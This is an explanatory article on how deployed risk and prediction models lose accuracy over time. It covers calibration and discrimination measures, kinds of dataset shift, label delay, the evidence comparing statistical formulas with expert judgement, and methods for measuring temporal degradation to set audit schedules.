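# How fast deployed predictive models degrade, and how often AI systems should be audited

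## What it means for a deployed model to get worse

A risk model is a formula or trained program that gives each case a probability or score for a future outcome. Hospitals use risk models to estimate whether a patient will die after surgery, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will default, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An organisation normally tests a model on cases with known outcomes before adopting it, and may then use it for years. Many models are frozen, meaning that nobody changes their parameters after deployment. But patients, borrowers and the economy keep changing, so an accuracy figure that was correct at the start can become wrong. Performance drift is change over time in a deployed model's measured accuracy, and its speed directly affects how often an outsider should check the model. "Accuracy" covers two properties of a risk model, and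 one can get worse while the other stays the same.

### From a probability to a decision

Many risk models are logistic regressions. With predictors X₁ to Xₖ (age, blood pressure, missed payments), the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

where p is the predicted probability of the outcome. The constant α sets the overall level of risk, and each β sets how much its predictor adds or takes away. Statisticians call the right-hand side the linear predictor. A neural network replaces the sum with something far more complicated, but it too ends in one number per case. The outcome is usually a yes-or-no event within a stated period, such as death within 30 days or default within twelve months.

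To act on the probability, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, at or above which a patient is treated or a loan is refused. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should be based on the harms of false positives and false negatives, and that a statistical optimum cannot replace that judgement. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false positives for each true positive. This ratio holds only while the model's probabilities are accurate, so that about 10% of tumours given a 10% risk are malignant.

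### Ranking and level

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. The standard measure is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Medical papers often call the same number the c-statistic. Lenders use the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.75 is a Gini of 0.50.

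The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The AUROC also depends on who is in the sample, because similar people are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. About a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more alike. A lower AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse.

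Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Its simplest measure is the O/E ratio:

O/E = number of observed outcomes / sum of the predicted probabilities

A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk, and a ratio above 1 that it underestimates. For a finer reading, an analyst fits a second, very small regression of the actual outcomes on the model's own linear predictor (LP):

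log(q / (1 − q)) = γ + S × LP

Here q is the probability that fits the outcomes in the new data. S is the calibration slope, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, which might predict nearly 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and nearly 0% for patients of whom 25% do. The calibration intercept is the value of γ when S is fixed at 1, ideally 0. A negative intercept means that predictions are too high on average. A model can have good values on all of these measures and still be miscalibrated, because overestimates in one range of risk may cancel underestimates in another, so statisticians also plot predicted against observed risk across the whole range.

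*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British comparison that shows how much calibration matters in practice. Two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost the same AUROC in two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men.

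### A worked example

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in a high-risk group and 1,000 in a low-risk group. Its model correctly predicts a risk of 10% for the first group and 2% for the second, and the clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 8%. Some years later, better general care has halved the true risk in both groups. The model is frozen, so its predictions have not changed. The table shows the number of outcomes that would occur without treatment.

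| | At deployment | After the risks halve |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high / low group | 10% / 2% | 10% / 2% |
| True risk, high / low group | 10% / 2% | 5% / 1% |
| Predicted outcomes | 120 | 120 |
| Observed outcomes | 120 | 60 |
| O/E ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.74 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.97 |
| AUROC | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Patients above the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 |

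An auditor who checked only the AUROC would find a difference of 0.005, which is far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 outcomes. But the clinic is now treating the first group at a true risk of 5%, well below its threshold of 8%. That threshold means the clinic accepts up to 11.5 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and it is now giving 19. Given how the clinic weighs the harms, treating nobody would be better than following the model.

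This problem is easy to fix by recalibration, which means adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to current outcomes without rebuilding it. Subtracting 0.74 from every linear predictor brings the two predictions to about 5% and 1%. The fix is this simple because the risk fell in both groups. If it had fallen only in the high-risk group, from 10% to 2%, the two groups would have had the same risk, the AUROC would have dropped to 0.5, and no adjustment to the overall level of the predictions could have restored the ranking.

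### Where the change comes from

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now meets. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the kinds of shift by splitting it in two equivalent ways:

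P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

The term P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, is the thing a risk model estimates.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. The model sees a different mix of cases, but each kind of case carries the same risk as before. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, lists longer life expectancy among the gradual causes of shift, and it can cause covariate shift by making the patient population older. A model that estimated P(Y | X) correctly everywhere would stay calibrated through this change. But real models are often inaccurate for cases that were rare in their training data, so an influx of ninety-year-olds can expose errors that were there from the beginning.

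Prior probability shift is a change in the outcome rate P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. During flu season, a larger share of coughing patients has flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as it did in summer. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how scores are distributed among people with the outcome and among people without it. But a model tuned to the old rate now gives everyone the wrong probability, because by Bayes' rule a new outcome rate multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor at every value of X. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that overall accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that have the outcome) also depend on the outcome rate, so they can set off an alarm about a model that still separates the cases as well as before. In the clinic above, precision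 fell from 10% to 5%.

With concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same inputs correspond to a different risk. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or loan policy. In a recession, a borrower is more likely to default than a borrower with the same income and debts was before it.

These categories assume that only one thing changes at a time. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) drops that assumption because clinical shifts often occur together. In one of its examples, researchers moved a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) from hospital patients to general practice, where far fewer patients have a clot. The model's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without a clot whom it classified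 correctly) also changed, which would not have happened if only the outcome rate had changed.

The kinds of shift can be hard to tell apart even with perfect records. If the clinic's overall outcome rate had fallen from 6% to 3% by pure prior probability shift, the new risks would be 5.1% and 0.98% by Bayes' rule, close to the 5% and 1% assumed in the example. No sample of realistic size could distinguish the two explanations, and the clinic over-treats patients above the threshold in either case. Identifying the kind of shift matters mostly for deciding which cause to look for.

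### Drift, and models that were never right

A deployed model can perform poorly without having drifted. An overfitted model has learned the random noise in its development data along with the pattern. From its first day in use, it ranks new cases less accurately than it ranked cases in development, and its predictions are too extreme.

Other models were never suited to the place that bought them. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) calls this setting drift, as distinct from temporal drift, although it doesn't require any change over time. A 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a program that predicted hip fracture from X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. The figure fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on traits such as age and sex, and on hospital details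 such as scanner model and order priority. The program seems to have relied much more on information about the hospital than on the hips themselves, so it could fail from the first day in a hospital with different scanners and practices.

Performance drift is a change over time, so detecting it takes at least two measurements, made on comparable cases at the same site with the same definition of the outcome. The measurements also have to differ by more than chance, since, as Wan and colleagues stress, a model's results vary from sample to sample even when no shift has occurred. If a model performs badly in its third year and nobody measured it earlier, there is no way to tell from that result whether it decayed or was already bad in its first week.

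A useful model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its predictions. If they treat the patients it flags and the treatment succeeds, some predicted deaths never happen and the O/E ratio falls below 1. A model that overestimates risk can produce the same ratio. Outcome records alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

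### Waiting for outcomes

Every measure so far needs outcomes, which arrive late. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the recording of the outcome that shows whether it was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this the blind period and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

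If a model predicts default within twelve months, an auditor who examines it in December 2026 can compute a full O/E ratio only for loans made by December 2025. If the economy turned in June 2026, the first loans made after the turn will not have complete outcomes until June 2027. In the meantime, the lender can see immediately that its applicants have changed. But, as Solozobov notes, it cannot see a change in P(Y | X) that leaves the inputs looking the same, which is the change most likely to make its decisions wrong. Substitute signals can help the lender detect some kinds of shift sooner, but not this one.

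Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so the model's own decisions hide the remaining cases, as Prati and de Faria point out. If an error leads the lender to reject good borrowers, its records will show almost no sign of the error.

### Validation, monitoring and audit

Validation tests a model's performance on a particular set of data, usually before the model is first used. Internal validation uses the population the development data came from. External validation uses new cases, either from another place or from a later time. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that passing such a test does not validate a model permanently, because patient populations and the ways staff measure inputs and outcomes differ between hospitals and change over time. Every model therefore becomes outdated eventually, usually at a date no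 one has specified.

In their example of variation between places, a model of Covid-19 mortality was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, but the range to expect at a new site ran from 0.23, where the model predicts about four times as many deaths as occur, to 1.89, where it predicts about half. For change over time, they cite EuroSCORE, a score for cardiac surgery, and a set of kidney-injury models. In both cases calibration worsened over the years, while the ability to rank patients by risk stayed roughly the same. They call for more validation, though these results mean that each validation describes a model's performance only at a particular place and time. Because they chose their cases to show that models expire, those cases cannot establish how quickly a typical model does.

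Monitoring is the routine measurement of a deployed model, usually by the organisation that runs it. An audit is a bounded examination of whether the model still meets stated criteria, carried out by someone independent of its operators. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, lists independence and an evidence-based approach among the principles of auditing. It distinguishes an organisation's internal audits from audits of its suppliers and from outside audits for certification or regulation.

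The meaning of "audit" varies between industries, which can mislead. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators in April 2026, treats comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of validation and monitoring. Internal auditors judge whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating that work. A bank can therefore truthfully report that its auditors have reviewed a model's controls even if no auditor has computed an O/E ratio.

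Monitoring measures a model continuously, but the people who do it may have reasons to want favorable results. An audit is independent but examines the model only now and then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current outside assessments of the most advanced AI systems as "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life". An audit of a hospital's risk score has the same limitation if nobody has measured how fast that score drifts.

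## Setting the baseline: statistical formulas against expert judgement

A hospital or bank deciding whether to stop using a model that has become less accurate needs to compare it with what would replace it, usually the judgement of the staff who previously made the decisions. Researchers have compared statistical formulas with expert judgement since the 1920s, nearly always to find out which was better at the time. Their results give an auditor a starting gap between model and expert, but much less information about how long that gap lasts.

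### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, a formula, table or program combines the facts, and the same inputs always produce the same prediction. Meehl was comparing how the facts were combined, not how they were gathered, so a nurse's remark that a patient seems withdrawn can go into a formula just as a test score can.

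*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Meehl's two main ground rules for a fair test of formulas against expert judgement. Both methods should use exactly the same data, and overfitting must not inflate the formula's score. Researchers can meet the second rule by testing the formula on cases not used to build it, by fixing the weights in advance, or by using a sample so large that chance hardly matters.

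The oldest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess predicted whether 3,000 Illinois parolees would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were favourable for each one. Three prison psychiatrists predicted the same outcomes. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades as well as the formula did, but were worse at predicting men's. By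 1954 Meehl had about 20 such studies, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

### How large the lead is

The best-known test of Meehl's conclusion is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

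In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same data, a difference counted as substantial if it was at least as large as the gap between hit rates of 60% and 50%, or between correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. (A correlation of 0 means predictions have no linear relation to outcomes, and 1 means they match perfectly.) By this rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and 8 favoured the experts. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less, so better information cannot explain the formulas' wins. The experts' training and experience made almost no difference.

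Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour, since a formula usually costs less to run. That is reasonable when deciding whether to adopt a formula, but less reassuring when checking one years later, because a formula that began level with the experts falls behind them as soon as it loses any accuracy. Although the formulas' average lead was 10%, they began with no clear lead in nearly half of these studies.

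Two later meta-analyses cover narrower ground. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, published over 56 years. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It excludes formulas whose designers had picked the inputs after seeing which ones worked. For job performance, the average correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, although the experts knew the jobs and often had extra information about the applicants. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48.

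### Why the lead looks smaller in medicine

A more recent review of medical prognosis is much less favourable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) covers 41 studies that compared prognostic models directly with clinicians. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 25% favoured the model, 28% favoured the clinicians, and 47% showed no significant difference. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models did better on it. The reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so the near-tie is uncertain.

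The review covers a different set of tasks, and doctors at the bedside often have information that a score lacks, so its results don't show that the formulas' lead has shrunk since the 1950s. Dawes and colleagues had already noticed the doctors' advantage in an intensive-care study from 1989, in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score based on physiology and chronic health. Two years later, other researchers reported that its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did.

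The 1989 comparison is unfair under Meehl's first ground rule because the specialist had more information than the formula, but it is the right comparison for an audit. Meehl wanted to isolate the effect of how data are combined. An auditor wants to know what would happen if the hospital switched the score off, and the specialist would still examine the patient then. An auditor who relies on a formula's advantage in a study where both sides had the same information may therefore overstate how much worse off the hospital would be without its model.

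*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the differences it found between rules and doctors probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. The hit rate alone therefore cannot show which method is better, because it ignores the harm that each kind of error does.

### A lead measured once

Meehl's ground rules do not require testing a formula on cases from a later period. A researcher can satisfy them all by splitting one year's records at random, building the formula on one half and testing it on the other. This test detects overfitting but cannot detect dataset shift, because both halves come from the same year.

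Where a study reported only how well a formula fitted its own data, Kuncel and colleagues used an equation to estimate how much accuracy it would lose on new cases, which is even further from a real test over time. The equation assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, an assumption that performance drift calls into question. Even so, under the strictest version of this correction, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Neither this review nor Grove and Meehl's account of the 136 studies reports how many formulas were tested on later cases, so the literature gives no average lead after, say, five years of use.

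Critics argued long ago that situations change and that a fixed formula cannot adapt as a person can. The extreme version of this objection was that a formula should not replace judgement unless it had been validated at a later time than it was built. Dawes and colleagues answered that this rests on "a simple error", the belief that nobody can modify a model from feedback. Analysts can re-estimate a model's weights as outcomes come in, while clinicians seldom learn systematically how their predictions turned out.

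This is a good defence only for a model that somebody maintains, because it depends on updating the formula. If a lender never does so, the critics' demand for a test on later cases looks quite modest.

Dawes and colleagues do describe some work with later data. At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have eliminated 55% of the applicants whom the psychology admissions committee rejected, and none whom it accepted. Before relying on the cut-off, he checked it on the following year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only people above it, then secretly included some below it who had other strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. This confirmed that the cut-off still agreed with the committee, but could not show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

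A stronger example is Rubin's 1980 analysis of 82 law schools over three years, which predicted students' results from their college grades and admission test scores. Rubin estimated separate weights for each school, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. On new data, these blended weights generally predicted results better than either the average weights or the weights fitted to the same school a year earlier. A school's own year-old formula was therefore generally not the best available, but this could be due to noise in the original weights as easily as to real change.

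### Why equal weights can outlast fitted ones

Some formulas depend less than others on circumstances staying the same. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) studied formulas whose weights had not been optimised. Its main example used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how faculty would later rate 111 Oregon graduate students. Fitted weights, tested on students outside the sample used to fit them, had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings. When Dawes put the predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though that comparison covered only 23 students.

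Equal weights did better because the fitted weights partly reflected noise in the data. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they do better. He argues that such crude formulas beat experts because people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, pathologists coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did.

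Even a formula that copies an expert's habits tends to beat the expert, because it applies them consistently. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) confirmed this across 35 studies, though the gain in correlation was below 0.1 in most of the medical and business tasks.

The Oregon result is about sampling noise, and all of the students entered within a few years of each other. Whether equal weights also last longer is a separate matter, and a small calculation shows when they should. Take two predictors that are uncorrelated with each other and measured on the same scale. If their correlations with the outcome are r₁ and r₂ and their weights are w₁ and w₂, the weighted sum has a correlation with the outcome of

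(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Suppose the correlations are 0.4 and 0.2 when an analyst fits the formula, so the best weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The table shows what happens if the correlations later change but the weights stay the same.

| Correlations of the two predictors with the outcome | Fitted weights (2 to 1) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2, at fitting | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 and 0.4, strengths swapped | 0.36 | 0.42 |
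| 0.2 and 0.1, both halved | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 and −0.2, second one reversed | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Equal weights lose little accuracy at the start and do better when the predictors trade places in importance. They don't help when every predictor weakens, and they do worse here when one changes direction. Grove and Meehl make a similar claim about moving between clinics. They say that if the best weights for two clinics differ a lot, an unweighted sum will usually do better in the second clinic than weights taken from the first. Two periods at one clinic can differ in the same way. But they also report that regression with fitted weights gave the best results in the 136 studies, and that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. A lender with a million past loans has enough data to estimate its weights precisely, so it would gain from equal weights only if the importance of its predictors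 shifted.

Another limit is that an equal-weight sum only ranks cases, so someone has to use past outcomes to convert the ranking into probabilities. Those probabilities go out of date when the overall level of risk changes, just as a fitted model's do. Equal weights can therefore make discrimination last longer, but they don't help with calibration.

### How far a formula can fall

Grove and Meehl argue that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several published studies, a 10% loss on moving to a new clinic is unlikely to erase its lead over the clinicians there. The same reasoning applies to a loss over time, but the size of the lead varies enormously between tasks. The next table includes the averages above, the other outcomes from Kuncel and colleagues, and a bankruptcy study that Dawes and colleagues describe. In that study, loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would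 fail within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical method was right 82% of the time. The last column gives the share of its above-chance accuracy that each formula could lose before the experts matched it. Chance is 0 for a correlation, 50% for the bankruptcy task and 0.5 for the AUROC.

| Prediction | Formula | Experts | Loss that erases the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in job training (correlation) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% |
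| Job performance (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Bankruptcy (hit rate) | 82% | 74% | 25% |
| Students' grades (correlation) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 17% |
| Career advancement (correlation) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 14% |
| Medical prognosis (median AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 9% |
| Other academic outcomes (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 2% |

A hiring formula could therefore lose a third of its predictive power and still predict better than interviewers, while a typical prognostic score can lose very little before it stops outperforming doctors. But these are averages from other institutions, and a particular hospital's doctors may be better or worse than the median.

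To turn a cushion into a length of time, divide the lead by the speed at which it shrinks:

years until experts draw level = lead / (formula's yearly loss − experts' yearly loss)

In the bankruptcy study, the formula led the loan officers by eight points. If the formula lost two points a year and the loan officers stayed the same, the lead would disappear in four years. If the officers also lost a point a year, it would take eight years, and if they improved by two points a year, it would take two. These rates are invented, but they show that an auditor who measures only the formula can't estimate how long its lead will last.

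Expert judgement is also an easy standard for a model to beat. For the clinic whose patients' risks had halved, the sensible alternative was a simple recalibration of the same model. A model should be repaired once a repaired version would make clearly better decisions, which may be years before unaided staff could outperform it. The comparison with experts matters most when no repair is available or when someone proposes withdrawing the model immediately.

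### Whether the experts change too

Kuncel and colleagues found no empirical evidence that expert judgement gains an advantage over a fixed formula in hiring when the jobs themselves change. They note that descriptions of what managers do have stayed much the same for decades, and that a formula's overall predictive power holds up well unless a weight changes sign. If jobs did change suddenly, they would use the experts' new opinions to revise the formula rather than let the experts decide case by case.

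Their first point is weaker than it sounds because most of the studies took only a single measurement, so they wouldn't show experts overtaking an ageing formula even if it happened often. The stability of managers' work is better evidence, but it doesn't apply to lending during a recession or to a hospital facing a new disease.

There is good reason to doubt that experts improve by themselves. They rarely receive feedback in practice, so Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which judges received any, to stay close to real conditions. The finding that experience makes little difference is another reason for doubt. Even if no individual expert changes, the group does. Grove and Meehl observe that clinics lose staff and hire people trained elsewhere under different supervisors, so the "subjective equation" in each practitioner's head may transfer to new conditions less well than a written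 formula. Because this evidence doesn't measure how fast expert accuracy changes, an auditor should treat that rate as unknown and measure it.

Expert judgement is harder to measure after deployment, because once staff see the model's score before they decide, their decisions no longer show what they would have done alone. An auditor also can't assume that staff who see the score predict better than the model alone. In the few settings that Dawes and colleagues review, people who received a formula's prediction and were free to improve on it did worse than the formula. The organisation can get the cleanest baseline by having staff write down their own probability for each case before launch. To keep that baseline current, it can take a small random sample of cases each year and hide the score until staff have recorded a prediction, then show it before anyone acts.

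Measuring the model's side of the comparison takes little work. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic worried about an imported formula should have a trainee or clerk tally its hits and misses until a few hundred cases have accumulated, which might take a couple of years. The clerk should also add up the predicted probabilities, since a tally of hits alone can miss a calibration problem. A few hundred cases are enough to detect only large changes in accuracy. With 300 cases, the margin of error on an 82% hit rate is about four percentage points. Two such tallies some years apart would probably reveal the loss of the formula's whole eight-point lead over the loan officers, but a two-point drop could easily be due to chance.

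## How to measure the rate at which accuracy changes

An auditor who measures a model's accuracy twice, some years apart, can tell that it changed but not why. The model may have aged, meaning that the world has changed since its training data was collected. Or the later cases may have been harder, so that even a newly trained model would have done badly on them. The cause matters for scheduling audits because ageing tends to continue, so its measured rate helps to predict the next year's loss of accuracy, whereas the cases may become easier again the following year.

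### Following one model

The simplest design compares a model's original accuracy with its accuracy on one later set of cases. Two points give an average rate, but they can't show whether the loss was steady or happened in one bad month. The original accuracy figure is often wrong too. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) found that mixing all years together before choosing the test cases tends to overstate how accurate a model would have been at deployment, because the model has trained on cases from years it could not yet have seen. Part of the apparent fall at the first later test then comes from the inflated baseline.

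A better design freezes the model and tests it on every period after deployment, which shows the shape of any change. Its weakness is that the scores also depend on how difficult each period's data is. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) describes a model that was trained on 2014 tweets to find the names of people, places and organisations, and then frozen. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale up to 100, stayed between 67 and 70 on tweets from 2015 to 2018, then jumped to 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The model hadn't changed, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier for it. A version trained on 2018 tweets scored 80.0 on the same 2019 tweets, so the old model was about two points behind a possible replacement even in the year it scored highest.

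Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish deterioration, the fall in a fixed model's score over time, from adaptation, the gain from retraining on newer data. Across four language tasks, their best model deteriorated significantly on only one, but newer training data helped on all four. An auditor can measure deterioration to check whether users are getting worse predictions than before, and an operator can measure adaptation to judge whether retraining is worthwhile.

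### A grid of training dates and test dates

An analyst can separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the test period by training the same kind of model in each period and testing each model on its own period and every later period. The accuracies in this grid are invented.

| Trained on data from | Tested in 2022 | Tested in 2023 | Tested in 2024 | Tested in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
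| 2022 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 2023 | | 83% | 83% | 72% |
| 2024 | | | 86% | 75% |
| 2025 | | | | 78% |

If the deployed model is the one from 2022, its operator sees only the top row, where accuracy appears stable for two years and then suddenly drops 11 points. An auditor who ran only one later test would report no change if the test was in 2024 and a large drop if it was in 2025.

The columns, by contrast, show that in every test year, accuracy is 3 points lower for each extra year of a model's age. The deployed model was losing accuracy every year, but the cases in 2023 and 2024 were easier and hid the loss. In 2025 the cases became harder, and even a new model scored only 78%. Of the 11 points lost since deployment, 9 come from age and 2 from harder cases, so retraining in 2025 would have recovered 9 of them. The top row alone can't separate these two effects, because the model's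 age and the test year increase together along a row.

Differences in difficulty between years also distort real grids. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained 21 image models to tell male from female students in American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The convolutional networks lost an average of 16.7 points on later years when trained on portraits up to 1944. When trained up to 1978, they scored 5.3 points higher on later years than on 1978 itself. A frozen network doesn't improve with age, so the 1978 portraits were probably harder than most of the later ones. The 1944 portraits look unusually easy. One large network scored 98.4% on them, while a version trained up to 1978 scored 87.6% on the 1978 portraits. Some of the steep fall after 1944 was therefore probably due to harder portraits in later years.

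The grid cannot by itself separate the effects of a model's age, its training year and the test year. Age is the test year minus the training year, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. The invented grid would contain exactly the same numbers if models never aged but better training data made each year's model 3 points more accurate than the last, and changes in the cases alone made the 2022 model score 80, 80, 80 and 69. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) explains that changing the statistical set-up cannot solve it when the three effects are independent and simply add up. An auditor therefore has to make an assumption, usually that models from different years were equally good when new.

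That assumption is safer when every model has the same design and amount of training data. Holzinger and Colletti gave each model all the data up to its date, which is realistic but gives later models more to learn from. Testing newer models on older cases is another check. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained models on roughly equal amounts of data to predict American politicians' parties from their tweets. On tweets from 2015, a model trained in 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 and a model trained in 2020 had 45.8. Better training data in later years can't explain that result, because the newer model would then have scored higher.

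### From a grid to a rate

Luu and colleagues reduce a grid to one number, the temporal degradation score. They fix the test period, to avoid confusing age with difficulty, and compare models trained at different times. Write S(t′→t) for the score of a model trained in period t′ and tested in period t. The calculation begins by comparing each model with the one trained in the test period itself:

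D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The sign term is −1 for a model trained before the test period and +1 for a model trained after it. If older and newer models both do worse than the matching model, D is negative for the older ones and positive for the newer ones, so the points lie along one rising line. For tests in 2025, the invented grid gives D = −9, −6, −3 and 0.

Next, fit a straight line to D against the training period and take the size of its slope:

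TD(t) = | Σ (D − D̄)(t′ − t̄′) / Σ (t′ − t̄′)² |

The sums run over the training periods, and a bar marks an average. For 2025, TD(t) is 15/5, or 3 points per year. The final score is the average of TD(t) over all test periods. The 2023 and 2024 columns also give 3, and the 2022 column has no slope because it has only one entry, so the grid's score is 3.

Across eight language tasks, Luu and colleagues found scores ranging from 7.72 points a year for predicting politicians' parties to 0.26 for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews. The low figure may be noise, since that was the only task without a statistically significant trend. The formula ignores the direction of each slope, so random variation produces a positive score even when the model isn't degrading. Fitting a straight line also hides sudden drops in accuracy.

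*Drift Happens* keeps the shape of the decline by averaging accuracy at each lag. If M(i, j) is the performance of a model trained up to period i and tested in period j, the lag ℓ is j − i, and

F(ℓ) = mean over i of M(i, i + ℓ)

This is the average along one diagonal of the grid. Holzinger and Colletti write that it separates distance in time from the difficulty of any single period, but in a small grid it does so only partly:

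| Lag in years | Accuracies at that lag | F(ℓ) | Average loss against a new model in the same test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 83, 86, 78 | 81.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 80, 83, 75 | 79.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 80, 72 | 76.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 69 | 69.0 | 9 |

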